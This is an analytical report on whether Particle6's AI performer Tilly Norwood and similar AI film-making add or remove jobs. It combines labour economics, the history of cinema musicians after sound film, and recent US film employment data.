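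That is the best evidence so far for van der Velden's argument that AI gets more productions made. It comes from an executive at the channel that bought the series, who knows what the channel could afford but also has a reason to defend the commission. If the executive is right, everyone who worked on the series gained a job that no conventional production would have provided. But the executive credits AI-generated scenery, not an AI actor, and the series has a real person on screen.

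### How this compares with a conventional shoot

IMDb's credits for Shane Black's science-fiction film *The Predator* list the usual departments for a feature with many visual effects, including writing, casting, cinematography, production design, art direction, editing and music, as well as the cast. A two-minute sketch would never have employed so many people, so the table below compares the kinds of job rather than the number. The table also includes some of the supporting trades that a physical shoot needs.

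| Job on a conventional shoot | In Particle6's productions with Norwood | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Van der Velden on the sketch, an outside director on the test scenes | Persists |
| Writer | ChatGPT drafted the sketch, but the studio has since taken on comedy writers | Shrank, then recovered |
| Actors | None on the sketch, van der Velden on the video and test scenes | Shrinks |
| Extras | Software can generate them | Vanishes in generated scenes |
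| Casting director | A team designs the character instead | Vanishes for AI characters |
| Director of photography | Hired for the test scenes | Persists on drama |
| Production and costume designers | Both credited on the video | Persists |
| Composer and singer | Software on the video, a composer on the test scenes | Shrinks |
| Editor | Credited on the video | Persists |
| Drivers, caterers, set builders | Little for them to do without a set | Vanishes in generated scenes |
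| Prompter or AI film-maker | Credited on the video and hired as staff | Appears |
| Head of character | Krage | Appears |

*Play Dead*, a Second World War thriller filmed in Melbourne on stages with giant digital screens, is a better guide to the number of jobs. The Premier of Victoria's *WW2 Thriller Filming At Docklands Studios Giant Screens* (2025) predicted more than 300, including 160 crew, 40 cast and extras, and 100 roles in post-production and digital effects. The state government subsidises the film, so it has a reason to give a high count, but the proportions are still useful. Two-thirds of those 300 jobs are on the shoot or in front of the camera.

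Van der Velden told TVBEurope that using AI is like "going straight into post", without a physical shoot. A fully generated version of *Play Dead* would therefore put most of those 200 jobs at risk. Many of the 100 people in post-production and effects would still have work if they could use the new tools, but the effects artists would also be at risk. Brodesser-Akner notes that conventional computer-generated imagery takes craftspeople thousands of hours, whereas AI renders images in seconds.

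We can also use the sketch to roughly estimate the work a feature film would take. If two minutes took van der Velden a month, a 90-minute film at the same rate would take one person 45 months, or nearly four years. If the 300 jobs on *Play Dead* lasted two months on average, they would add up to 50 years of work. The real difference would be smaller, because the estimate leaves out anyone who helped her and a good feature needs far more care than a short sketch, but the AI film would have to take more than ten times the estimated work to match *Play Dead*.

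### What the character cost and how much it saves

Creating Norwood cost $60,000, according to a summary of news coverage about van der Velden's Good Morning America interview. That is about £45,000, the same as a year's salary for the creative AI producer Particle6 advertised for. Divided among 15 people, it comes to $4,000 each. Either most of them worked on the character for only a few weeks, or the figure excludes the time of people the company was already paying.

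It isn't entirely clear who paid, either. According to the summary, Particle6 invested the money, but in No Film School's *Tilly Norwood's Creator Denies BFI Funding Was Used*, van der Velden says she funded Norwood herself through Xicoia. She describes Xicoia as an independent company with a service agreement with Particle6, so the labour could be split between the two companies' accounts.

In September 2025, the Daily Telegraph reported the company's claim that using Norwood could cut production costs by 90%. Particle6 has not published a production budget that would let outsiders check this. The figure seems to describe productions built around the AI character, where the studio can do without a set, a crew and most of the cast, so it would be a mistake to apply it to film-making in general. Van der Velden has separately used the figure of "up to 90 percent" for the reduction in a production's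 carbon footprint.

Her usual estimate for AI production is lower, at "about half the time, half the cost". She told The Ankler that on a traditional film or series, her team goes through the shot list and picks out shots that AI could make, such as views of a location or animals, which cuts the budget and the schedule by 50%. She added that the production would then have more money and time for scenes with actors. But the budget falls by the full 50% only if none of the saving is spent on more days with actors.

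Other film-makers have spent far less. *Dreams of Violets*, a 75-minute AI-generated feature shown at a major film festival in 2026, cost $2,000 and took three months, according to an editor's note in the reprint of Brodesser-Akner's profile. That budget wouldn't cover one person's wages for three months, so its makers must have worked largely unpaid or left their own time out of the figure. Particle6 credited 18 people on a single music video, which suggests that the number of people on an AI production depends heavily on how polished its makers want it to be. *Critterz*, an animated feature backed by OpenAI, is a less useful comparison because it replaces animators' work rather than a live-action shoot.

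### The two feature films

Considine (2026) reports in *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character* that Particle6 was still bringing in its main collaborators when it announced *Misaligned* in July 2026. The studio plans to give AI training to the film-makers and crew who join its own team of more than 30. On 1 December Creamer still listed *Misaligned* among the studio's "recently confirmed" projects.

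The film has probably given writers work already. By the time Brodesser-Akner visited London in the spring, van der Velden had assembled comedy writers to develop a "dramatic comedy" about the hostility towards Norwood, which sounds like the same film. The prospects for actors are less clear. Particle6 has announced no human cast, and it did not name actors among the professions it would recruit. IBM expects some scenes to be fully generated and others to use motion capture. Someone would have to perform the motion-capture scenes, but van der Velden has played Norwood every time so far.

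*Storm Dogs*, a family film about five dogs trying to bring a lost two-year-old home through a storm, offers actors more. Taylor (2026), in *Tilly Norwood Creators Team With ‘Lion King’ Director Rob Minkoff*, reported in September that Minkoff would spend the coming months developing the story, characters and screenplay with the studio. GeekTyrant's *STORM DOGS Film Project Teams THE LION KING Director Rob Minkoff* described him only as "in advanced discussions", but by December Creamer called him attached. The studio plans to start production in 2027.

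According to GeekTyrant, the studio will film the human roles conventionally, except for the toddler. For the toddler and the dogs, it is developing a process that transfers an actor's expressions, movements and timing to the animated characters. If it keeps to this plan, the film will employ actors for the live-action roles and for at least some of the six animated leads. Laura Hafes, who leads development of the studio's hybrid films, has also promised "real actors, directors and the crews behind them".

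Some people would still lose work compared with a conventional version, including child performers, animal trainers and the animators who usually create talking animals. But few parents would want a two-year-old on a set with floodwater and damaged bridges, and van der Velden says the film would be extraordinarily difficult to make with conventional methods alone. This makes it more plausible than usual that nobody would have made the film without AI.

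More films may follow. *AI actress Tilly Norwood ignites Hollywood debate on automation vs. authenticity* (Tsavkko Garcia, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that van der Velden had signed about 60 nondisclosure agreements for film projects with Norwood, most with budgets of $10 million to $50 million. The article's subheading calls these "60 movie deals", but a nondisclosure agreement only requires the signers to keep their discussions private. A year later, *Misaligned* is the only feature with Norwood that Particle6 has announced.

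## Economic reasoning on when an AI performer adds jobs and when it removes them

Tilly Norwood's productions have so far needed fewer actors and set workers than conventional shoots. The claim that AI creates jobs therefore holds only if lower costs lead to many more productions or the new methods give people new kinds of work. Economists have a standard way to weigh these gains against the jobs lost.

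### Lost tasks, cheaper films and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. When a machine takes over a task, people lose that work (the displacement effect). The product also becomes cheaper to make, and if customers buy more of it, employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do (the productivity effect). A technology can also create new tasks that only people can do (the reinstatement effect).

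The table applies this to film-making.

| | Work lost | More work because costs fall | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Background and supporting parts, retakes | Human parts in hybrid films that were too expensive before | Motion capture for AI characters |
| Crew | Shooting days, work on location | Live-action scenes in the same hybrid films | Designing light and costumes for generated scenes |
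| AI film-makers | Matching and repairing clips, as the tools improve | More shots to generate and edit | Prompting, developing a character's personality |

Much of the lost work is in minor roles and crew jobs. Pierrepont (2026), in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*, suggests that low-budget productions, advertisers and makers of short videos might want to replace some of their background or supporting roles. AI can also reduce shooting days, because software can make establishing shots, inserts and cutaways for "pennies on the dollar". Those shots contain little acting, so losing them hurts crews more than leading actors.

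Van der Velden recommends the new tasks to actors, telling FEED (2026) that they should be ready to "do motion capture and license out their digital avatar". Motion capture is ordinary work. Licensing an avatar would add to actors' earnings but not to their jobs, because a licence pays an actor without providing a day's work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks always raise the demand for labour, while automation raises it if the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect and lowers it if the reverse is true. The size of the saving therefore matters. An AI extra that saves a producer almost nothing still takes a person's job without making more films affordable, whereas a technology that makes films much cheaper might create work elsewhere.

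New tasks may also come too slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their method to American industries and attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. Their finding covers the whole economy, so it doesn't show what will happen in film, but it is a reason not to assume that enough jobs such as head of character will appear. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, expects that AI may bring both job losses and more specialised roles, so total employment could rise or fall.

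### How many more productions it would take

The total amount of work in the industry equals the number of titles multiplied by the labour that goes into each:

total jobs = titles made × labour per title

Van der Velden expects AI to lead to "a three-fold increase in production", in the words of Screen Daily's headline. If that means three times as many titles, total jobs would fall if labour per title dropped below one third of today's level and rise if it stayed above that.

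Her company also advertises cost reductions of up to 90%. If labour fell by the same proportion, each title would need a tenth of today's work, so tripling output would leave 30% of today's jobs (3 × 0.1 = 0.3). Output would have to rise tenfold to keep the number of jobs the same.

The 90% figure concerns cost, however, and may not apply to all labour. If a $20 million film pays its star $10 million, replacing the star with an AI character could halve the budget but remove only one job. Replacing 200 extras would save far less money and remove 200 jobs, though short ones. Labour per title could therefore fall by much less than cost, or by more.

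Van der Velden has also given smaller figures for the savings. In Drop Media's *You Won’t Need a Crew to Make a Hit Show* (2025), she said Particle6 was cutting costs by 60%, and she has since spoken of "half the cost". The result depends heavily on which figure we use.

| Fall in labour per title | Rise in output needed to keep jobs steady | Jobs if output triples (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 150 |
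| 60% | 2.5 times | 120 |
| 67% | 3 times | 100 |
| 90% | 10 times | 30 |

The forecast implies considerably more work than today if her more modest savings figures are right, but the loss of most jobs if the saving her company advertises is right. She can't consistently use the largest saving to attract clients and the smallest to reassure actors, unless she means different kinds of production.

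She also asked Drop Media why anyone would refuse a tool offering "10x output for 10% of the cost". Neither reading of that offer adds jobs if labour falls in line with cost. If she meant ten times as many titles at a tenth of the cost each, the number of jobs would stay the same, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. If she meant that the whole tenfold output would cost a tenth of today's total, each title would cost 1% of what it does now, and nine in ten jobs would go.

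### When lower costs lead to more work

How much output rises depends on how strongly the people who pay for productions respond to lower costs. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, ε. For small changes, ε is the percentage rise in output for each 1% fall in cost. For large changes, we can treat output as being multiplied by k^ε when cost falls to 1/k of its old level.

If labour per title falls in proportion to cost, it also falls to 1/k. Multiplying the two gives the change in total jobs:

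new jobs ÷ old jobs = k^ε × 1/k = k^(ε − 1)

Employment grows only if the elasticity, ε, is greater than 1, meaning that output rises by a larger factor than cost falls. If cost falls tenfold and output triples, then 10^ε = 3 and ε is about 0.48, less than half of what employment growth requires. With a 60% cut in cost and the same rise in output, ε is about 1.2.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) derives the same condition for an industry where competition lowers prices as productivity rises, and uses it to explain why automation first added manufacturing jobs and later removed them. During the nineteenth century, American cotton workers became nearly 30 times as productive, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. By the late twentieth century, most people had all the cloth they wanted, so they no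 longer bought much more when prices fell. The number of production workers in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although foreign competition caused some of that loss.

Bessen argues that demand responds strongly to lower prices while most potential buyers can't afford a product, and weakly once they have enough of it. Film has features of both stages. Many scripts are never filmed for lack of money, and many small businesses have never commissioned a commercial. In this part of the market, production may be like cloth in 1820, too expensive for most potential buyers. Van der Velden's forecast is most plausible here.

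McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* projects that the time Americans spend watching video will level off, so if the number of titles then tripled, the average title would get a third of the viewing time. McKinsey also expects American spending on original films and programmes to fall by 2% a year, before any effect of AI. If labour falls in proportion to cost, the number of jobs rises and falls with total spending. Making three times as many titles at a tenth of the cost each would then cut both production spending and jobs by 70%.

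Lower production costs may also fail to benefit viewers, whose demand is supposed to grow. Bessen assumes that savings lead to lower prices, but a streaming subscriber pays the same monthly fee whatever each series costs to make. McKinsey reports that seven buyers account for 84% of American spending on content, and it expects distributors to capture most of the value from faster and cheaper production. Distributors that keep the savings as profit don't need to commission more productions.

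McKinsey's evidence on the size of the savings is more favourable to workers. The executives it interviewed saw potential for productivity gains of 5 to 10% in particular uses, and it estimates that AI could affect about a fifth of spending on original content within five years. Even if AI removed all the labour in that fifth, output would need to rise by only 25% to offset the lost work. But these figures describe an industry that adds AI to its existing methods, and Particle6 is trying to replace many of those methods.

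### The last 30% of a budget

When Particle6's founder told Sky News that AI shots can rescue productions, she meant those that can't find "the last 30% of their budget".

Suppose a producer has raised 7 million of a film's 10 million budget and uses AI, at negligible cost, for the shots that would have used the other 3 million. If the film would not have been made otherwise, AI has added 7 million of paid work. If the producer would have raised the rest of the money anyway, AI has removed 3 million of paid work.

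Let p be the chance that the film would not have gone ahead. On average, AI adds work if

7p − 3(1 − p) > 0

which simplifies to p > 0.3. The chance that nobody would have made the film must be more than 30%.

For the rescue argument to hold, the chance that a film would not have been made without AI must exceed the share of the budget that AI replaces. That chance must be above 50% if AI replaces half of the budget, and above 90% if it replaces 90%. This condition is fairly easy to meet for a hybrid film with some generated scenery, but very hard to meet for a film that AI generates almost entirely.

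The same rule applies to each occupation separately. If AI takes over 10% of the actors' work on the film and 60% of the set builders', actors gain on average when p is above 10%, but set builders gain only when it is above 60%. Van der Velden's usual examples of shots to replace are views of a location or animals, and replacing those takes little work from actors. She has a good argument that some uses of AI help actors, but it would be much weaker if Norwood appeared in the generated shots in a part that a person would have played.

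Lower costs seem to have got some productions made. The Dutch history series *Straten van Toen* is one, if its commissioning executive is right. Bain's *Tech in Content Production* describes a science-fiction script that a major studio sold because it didn't expect to make its money back. The buyer replanned the film with virtual production, cut the budget by more than 40%, and earned over seven times that budget at the box office. By the rule above, the cut added work if the film had a better than 40% chance of never being made at the original price. That seems likely, since one studio had already given up on it. The same argument about cost applies to synthetic performers, though virtual production is a different technology.

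McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* likewise expects that independent producers could work without raising as much financial backing. But once backers know that AI can fill a 30% funding gap, they have less reason to offer the full amount. Van der Velden told Drop Media that commissioners already ask Particle6 whether it can make a show for a given price, and that "we're saying yes". Some of those commissioners may have had no more to spend, but others may have offered less because they expected Particle6 to agree. In those cases, the availability of AI would have caused the funding gap.

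The gain also depends on where the 7 million comes from. If the investors would otherwise have put it into a different film, rescuing this one moves work from one crew to another and the industry gains nothing. The full 7 million counts as a gain only if it would otherwise have been spent outside film-making. That is unlikely for a broadcaster with a fixed annual drama budget, but quite likely for a bakery paying for its first commercial.

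### Assumptions behind the calculations

All these sums simplify a good deal:

- They treat every title as the same size, although a two-minute sketch and a feature film each count as one title.
- They assume that labour falls in proportion to cost, which fails for a film with an expensive star or many cheap extras.
- They count amounts of work, not people or pay. Ten jobs of one week each are worse for most workers than one job lasting ten weeks.
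- They assume that producers keep the savings. A producer who spends them on more shooting days with actors loses fewer jobs than the formula predicts.
- The rescue calculation ignores the wages of the people who make the AI shots. If those shots cost 600,000, all of it wages, the threshold drops from 30% to 24%.
- They leave out backlash. Pierrepont lists boycotts, union disputes and damage to a studio's reputation as costs of using an AI performer, and these would reduce both the saving and the extra output.
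- They assume that new titles don't take viewers or money from existing ones, which would reduce work on conventional films.

The last assumption favours van der Velden, while the fourth and fifth bias the results against her. The others could bias them either way. Whether AI creates jobs overall therefore depends on quantities nobody has measured well, above all how much labour per title falls and how strongly output responds.

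### Who gains and who loses when the total rises

An industry that makes 100 titles a year with 30 jobs on each has 3,000 jobs. If AI cuts the labour on each title by 60% and output triples, total employment grows to 3,600 jobs.

| | Jobs per title before | Jobs per title after | Total before | Total after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 600 | −40% |
| Set and location crew | 15 | 4 | 1,500 | 1,200 | −20% |
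| Post-production and AI | 5 | 6 | 500 | 1,800 | +260% |
| Everyone | 30 | 12 | 3,000 | 3,600 | +20% |

The industry gains 600 jobs overall, but actors lose 400. The one-third rule applies to each occupation separately, so when output triples, any group whose work per title falls by more than two-thirds ends up with less work. The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles Particle6's record, in which editors and prompters are common and outside actors are rare.

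Some people can move between the groups. Particle6 has turned a video editor into a senior AI film-maker and an actor into its head of character. But an actor who loses a small part in a drama may have neither the training nor the wish to do any of the table's 1,300 new jobs in post-production and AI. An overall increase in jobs doesn't compensate the people who lose theirs unless they can get the new ones.

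Well-known actors could do better than unknown ones. Van der Velden told Drop Media that actors would license digital twins to several productions at once, which would let them "scale their work and earn more". That may well be true for a star. But if one actor's twin plays three leading roles at the same time, two other actors miss a part. Total earnings could stay the same or rise while fewer people earn them.

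### Photography and animation

Halliwell reported that Van der Velden has compared AI to photography, which did not end painting. The comparison is reasonable as a prediction about an art form but weak as an argument about jobs, because an art form can survive while many of its practitioners lose their living. Photography took much of the market for miniature portraits, and the survival of painting was little help to miniaturists who lost their customers. Live-action film could likewise survive with fewer people making it.

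She also compares her work to animation, and has said that creating Norwood was like drawing a character. TVBEurope used "Tilly is my Mickey Mouse" as a headline. But a character that looks human competes with actors more directly than a cartoon mouse does.

Animation also created many jobs because drawing a film by hand takes a lot of labour, whereas AI is attractive because it takes so little. Computer-generated imagery is a more encouraging precedent, since studios used it to make more ambitious films instead of cheaper ones. McKinsey reports that average blockbuster budgets have risen by 30% over two decades, with such imagery shaping the most expensive films. If producers used AI that way, labour per title might hardly fall, but the savings that Particle6 promises its clients would mostly disappear too.

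### What happened to cinema musicians

The arrival of sound film is a closer comparison, because a machine replaced performers while their industry grew, and both the union and the government counted the results. Before 1927, musicians accompanied silent films live, and about 22,000 of them worked in American cinemas in 1926, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), published by the New York musicians' union. A 15-piece orchestra could cost a cinema nearly $50,000 a year, whereas sound equipment cost $9,000 to $15,000, so an owner who dismissed such an orchestra could recover the price of the equipment in under four months.

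Sound films drew larger audiences. In July 1929 a Fox executive said cinemas were doing 30% more business than the year before, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*. Allegro puts weekly attendance at 50 million in 1926 and 90 million in 1930. Meanwhile, the number of musicians working in theatres fell by about half, from 19,780 in the financial year 1928–29 to 9,795 in 1930–31, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) found from the levy that union members paid on their earnings.

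The identity above explains how musicians could lose jobs during a boom. Between 1926 and 1930, attendance rose by 80%, but the number of musicians per million visits fell by about three-quarters. Keeping all 22,000 employed would have required about 200 million visits a week, an implausible number in a country of 123 million people.

Other workers gained jobs, because a sound projector usually needed two licensed operators, whereas one man and a boy had run the silent machine. The large cinema chains told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that they and other cinemas had added more operators than the roughly 10,000 musicians who lost their jobs. They may have exaggerated, because the union that included projectionists grew by only about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931. Either way, the new operators were not former musicians.

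The Depression began during this change, which makes it hard to tell how many musicians would have lost work anyway. In Britain, 4,478 musicians were registered as unemployed in June 1931, and the Minister of Labour told Parliament that she had no information on how far talking films were responsible (Hansard, 1931). To get around this problem, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) conducted a second study in Washington, D.C., which it believed the Depression had affected less than any other city of its size.

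In the city's segregated cinemas for white audiences, the number of permanent musicians fell from 170 to 70. The number of projection workers rose only from 103 to 107, because most of the new operators were former assistants. These assistants' pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40, but across the two occupations the cinemas lost 96 jobs.

Job losses also depended on what the musicians did. The three grandest cinemas, where the orchestra also played for live variety acts and occasional concerts, kept 61 of their 78 musicians, while the five large cinemas that showed only films kept 8 of 58. Musicians were much more likely to keep their jobs where audiences came partly for a live performance than where they played in the background. If the same holds for AI, stars are less likely than extras to lose work.

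The comparison with sound film is limited because one recorded soundtrack could replace an orchestra in every cinema that showed the film, whereas an AI character replaces at most one performer in each role. Sound film also took over nearly all the music in ordinary cinemas within a few years, and AI may never take over acting so completely.

The investigators then tried to trace 101 of the displaced Washington musicians. Eleven had found full-time work in music, mostly in hotels and restaurants, and 19 had part-time work. Another 21 had taken up other occupations, 22 had no job, 20 had left the city and the remaining eight could not be found. Radio was the main hope for new work, and one local station's payments to musicians rose from $3,895 in 1929 to $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But the 81 musicians who broadcast in April 1931 earned an average of $63 for the four weeks,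 while a theatre job paid at least $75 a week.

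## Employment figures and studies of creative work since generative AI

The American film and television industry was already shrinking when generative AI reached film-makers. This makes AI's effect harder to measure than that of sound film, for which government investigators could count the musicians who had left each cinema.

### Jobs in American film and television

American film and sound recording companies had 423,800 jobs in April 2023, the month before Hollywood's writers went on strike, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*. By October 2026 they had 328,400, according to preliminary figures in the bureau's *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, a loss of about 95,000 jobs, or 23%.

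Those totals include staff at cinemas and record companies. Employment in film and video production alone has fallen more. The table shows averages of the monthly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026).

| Period | Production jobs | Compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 244,000 | −13% |
| 2022 | 280,000 | |
| 2023 | 228,000 | −19% |
| 2024 | 217,000 | −23% |
| 2025 | 193,000 | −31% |
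| February 2026 (preliminary) | 185,000 | −34% |

The choice of starting year matters because 2022 was a boom year, with production employment 15% higher than in 2019. Of the 87,000 jobs lost between 2022 and 2025, the first 36,000 or so only returned the industry to its size before the pandemic. Measured from 2019, the fall to 2025 is 21%.

These figures also leave out the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information*, an annual index that includes them, fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025. The index covers cinemas as well as production, and payroll jobs in the two combined fell by 21%. The gap suggests that some people who lost staff jobs carried on as freelancers. It widened in 2025, when the index fell by 1.4% and the payroll count fell by nearly 7%.

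The number of workplaces in the industry rose slightly, from 39,310 in the second quarter of 2025 to 39,797 in the first quarter of 2026. This fits van der Velden's picture of many small studios making more things, but it would also fit laid-off staff setting up their own companies.

Film and video companies employed about as many actors in 2025 as in 2022, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates. The estimate was 18,950 in May 2022, 15,530 in May 2023, and 19,410 in 2025, though the 2025 figure covers a slightly wider category that includes sound recording. From 2022 to 2025, the number of producers and directors fell by a third, from 59,210 to 39,270.

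The survey is too imprecise to show whether the number of actors employed rose or fell modestly. The 2022 estimate has a relative standard error of 9.7%, so the true number could easily have been anywhere from 15,300 to 22,600, and both later estimates fall inside that range. The drop in producers and directors is far too large to be sampling error. The survey also pools three years of responses, which blurs any recent change, and it excludes the self-employed. Many actors work for payroll firms that production companies use, so they aren't counted under film.

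The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 67,500 acting jobs in 2025 across all industries, including theatres and theme parks. It expects the same number in 2035, while projecting 3% growth for all occupations. It expects so little growth in acting because film and television companies now care more about profit than about adding programmes and subscribers, and because AI "may replace some actors in certain subfields". It still expects about 6,300 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who leave the profession.

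The unemployment rate among people who last worked in film and sound recording rose from 10.7% in September 2026 to 19.3% in October, but this jump may well be noise, because the rate comes from a household survey that reaches few people from any one small industry. The number of payroll jobs rose slightly in the same month.

### Shooting days in Los Angeles

FilmLA, which issues filming permits in Los Angeles, publishes a count of shoot days. FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* defines a shoot day as one crew's permission to film at one or more locations within 24 hours.

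FilmLA counted 36,792 shoot days in the Los Angeles area in 2022 (*Los Angeles Area Filming Maintains Pre-Pandemic Levels Through 2022*) and 19,694 in 2025 (*Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*), a fall of 46%.

On-location filming in Los Angeles has kept falling in 2026, though more slowly. Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, reported 4,171 shoot days for July to September, compared with 9,066 in the same months of 2022 (FilmLA, *L.A. Filming Pulls Back as Pandemic Production Shift Subsides*). With 5,121 days in the first quarter (FilmLA, *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming*) and 4,711 in the second, the total for the first nine months of 2026 was 14,003, half the total for the same period of 2022.

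If AI were the main cause, the kinds of filming it can most easily replace should have shrunk the most. FilmLA's figures for the second quarter of 2026 don't fit this pattern well.

| Type of filming | Shoot days | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Reality television | 676 | −39.9% |
| Television drama | 732 | −6.4% |
| Television comedy | 57 | −43.0% |
| Feature films | 443 | −19.9% |
| Commercials | 543 | −21.5% |
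| Other, including online content, short films and documentaries | 2,118 | +10.0% |

Reality television lost 448 shoot days, equal to about two-thirds of the overall decline, even though AI can do little to replace the real people these shows depend on. The comedy figure is a very poor measure of local production because most local comedies film on soundstages, which this count omits. Comedy shoot days then jumped to 193 in the third quarter.

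Commercials are the most plausible case of AI taking work. A brand that buys a generated advertisement doesn't need a permit to film in the street. A loss of 149 shoot days in a quarter could be due to AI, but it could also be due to brands moving their money to social media or filming somewhere cheaper.

A shoot day with a crew of four counts as much as one with a crew of 200. The growth is in online content, short films and documentaries, which tend to use small crews, so paid work in Los Angeles has probably fallen faster than the number of shoot days.

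### Other causes of the decline

Much of the decline happened too early for AI to explain it. Production employment fell from 289,100 in October 2022 to 233,400 in January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release and before either of the 2023 strikes. That drop accounts for more than half of the total loss up to February 2026. Most of those 55,700 jobs were lost in a single month, so some of the drop may be a quirk of the statistics, but employment never returned to its 2022 level.

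Writers were on strike from May to September 2023, and actors from July to November. Production employment fell by 47,700 jobs between April and October, and 28,700 of those jobs had returned by February 2024.

Employment fell by another 47,600 over the following two years, though the recovery should have continued if the strikes had been the only problem. AI is most plausible as a cause in this period, because the tools were improving quickly and companies had time to adopt them. But generators that can make usable drama arrived late. Particle6's tools were still limited to 30-second clips in July 2026, five months after these figures end.

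Production has also moved abroad. According to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*, a report commissioned by several Hollywood unions found that the share of the major studios' film cast and crew who worked on films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72% to 43%. For television, the share fell from 86% to 58%. If the studios' total workforce had stayed the same size, 40% fewer people would have worked on such films and 33% fewer on such series.

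Falls of that size could account for the whole loss of American production jobs even if AI had no effect. But the shift may have taken many years, and the unions have a reason to stress it because they want government support to bring production back. Incentives clearly influence where producers film. Fuster reported that productions receiving California's tax credit accounted for 40% of on-location scripted shooting in Los Angeles in the third quarter of 2026, double the share a year earlier.

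Production spending has been falling internationally too, so moving work abroad can't be the full explanation either. Streaming companies spent heavily to attract subscribers until about 2022 and have since tried to make a profit. Viewers have also been spending more of their time on user-made videos.

Between 2022 and 2024, the film and sound recording industry's output rose by about 2% while the labour that went into it fell by about 20%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These productivity figures initially seem like better evidence of AI's effect, because producing similar output with less labour is consistent with machines displacing workers.

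However, most of this improvement came in 2023, when output per hour rose by 21%. Output here roughly means the industry's sales, adjusted for price changes. During the strikes, companies kept selling films and series they had already made while hardly anyone was making new ones, so sales held up while hours worked fell sharply. In 2024, output per hour rose by a more ordinary 6.7%, and output fell.

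In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, the economics writer Joseph Politano (2026) counts more than 200,000 jobs lost across America's creative industries in four years. Film and sound recording accounted for nearly half of the losses, and publishing for more than 70,000. Every branch of the digital arts has lost jobs, while in-person entertainment is still growing at a healthy pace. Politano considers this contrast perhaps the clearest sign of AI's effect.

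The comparison is sensible, but social media could produce the same pattern, since people who watch short videos at home are watching less television but not necessarily going to fewer concerts. Politano acknowledges that these causes are hard to separate. A studio that has replaced people with AI may also never disclose it, because its use of AI may anger the public and weaken its copyright.

Growth in live entertainment offers screen actors a little alternative work. Theatre companies provide only a tenth of acting jobs, and their actors earned a median of $25.53 an hour in May 2025, compared with $29.05 for all actors.

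### The forecast that executives made

In January 2024 the consultancy CVL Economics published *Future Unscripted*, a forecast often repeated in news reports about AI and Hollywood. The firm had surveyed 300 executives and managers in the entertainment industries late in 2023. Several artists' organisations commissioned the work, including the Animation Guild, a union whose members had good reason to worry about losing work to AI.

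Three-quarters of the respondents said that generative AI had already helped eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their divisions. CVL estimated that AI would affect about 204,000 American entertainment jobs by 2026, including about 118,500 in film, television and animation, or 21.4% of the jobs in those fields.

CVL counted a job as "affected" if AI was likely to disrupt enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. If a studio merged two sound editors' jobs into one, for example, both jobs would count as affected, though only one would disappear.

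The forecast period is now ending. Between January 2024 and February 2026, employment in film and video production fell 19.5%, from 230,200 to 185,200. This is close to CVL's 21.4%, but mostly by coincidence. The employment figure is a net loss from all causes, including those described above, whereas CVL predicted how many jobs AI alone would change. CVL's percentage also covers a larger workforce, since it implies a total of about 554,000 jobs, more than twice the number in production.

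Some headlines treated the forecast as a prediction that AI would eliminate 118,500 jobs, which was almost certainly too high. The whole film and sound recording industry has lost about 95,000 payroll jobs since April 2023, so AI could have eliminated 118,500 only if many new jobs had appeared at the same time or most of the losses had fallen on freelancers.

About a third of the executives expected AI to displace sound editors, 3D modellers, re-recording mixers, and audio and video technicians within three years. The industry employed 8,800 audio and video technicians in 2022 and 8,960 in 2025, though the later figure includes sound recording. The employment survey pools three years of data, which could hide a recent fall, but there is no sign yet of the expected displacement. Producers and directors have fared much worse, probably because their jobs depend on how many productions go ahead.

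None of this proves that CVL was wrong about AI changing jobs, because its forecast was too loosely defined to test against employment data. A technician who now uses AI to clean up dialogue, for example, has an affected job but still appears in the figures as one technician.

### What creative workers report

In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union for writers and illustrators, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 British novelists for *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025), and 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income.

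People who have lost work are more likely to answer a survey about losing work, so these percentages are probably too high for the professions as a whole. Still, translators can often tell why they lost work, because clients who used to send them texts to translate now send machine translations to correct.

An actor who stops getting calls from a casting director usually doesn't know whether the producer used a synthetic performer, hired someone else, moved the shoot to Hungary or cancelled it. Actors' reports of losing work to AI are therefore better evidence when the actor can observe the replacement, as when a narrator hears an AI voice reading the next book in a series.

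### Comparing exposed work with other work

Researchers can better estimate AI's effect by comparing work it can do with work it can't, before and after a new tool appears. Economists call this design difference-in-differences.

Suppose a website carries 100 advertisements a week for logo designers and 100 for plumbers. A year after an image generator comes out, it carries 70 for designers and 90 for plumbers. The economy has presumably weakened for everyone, so the researchers subtract the plumbers' 10% fall from the designers' 30% fall and attribute the remaining 20 percentage points to AI:

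effect of AI = change in exposed work − change in comparison work

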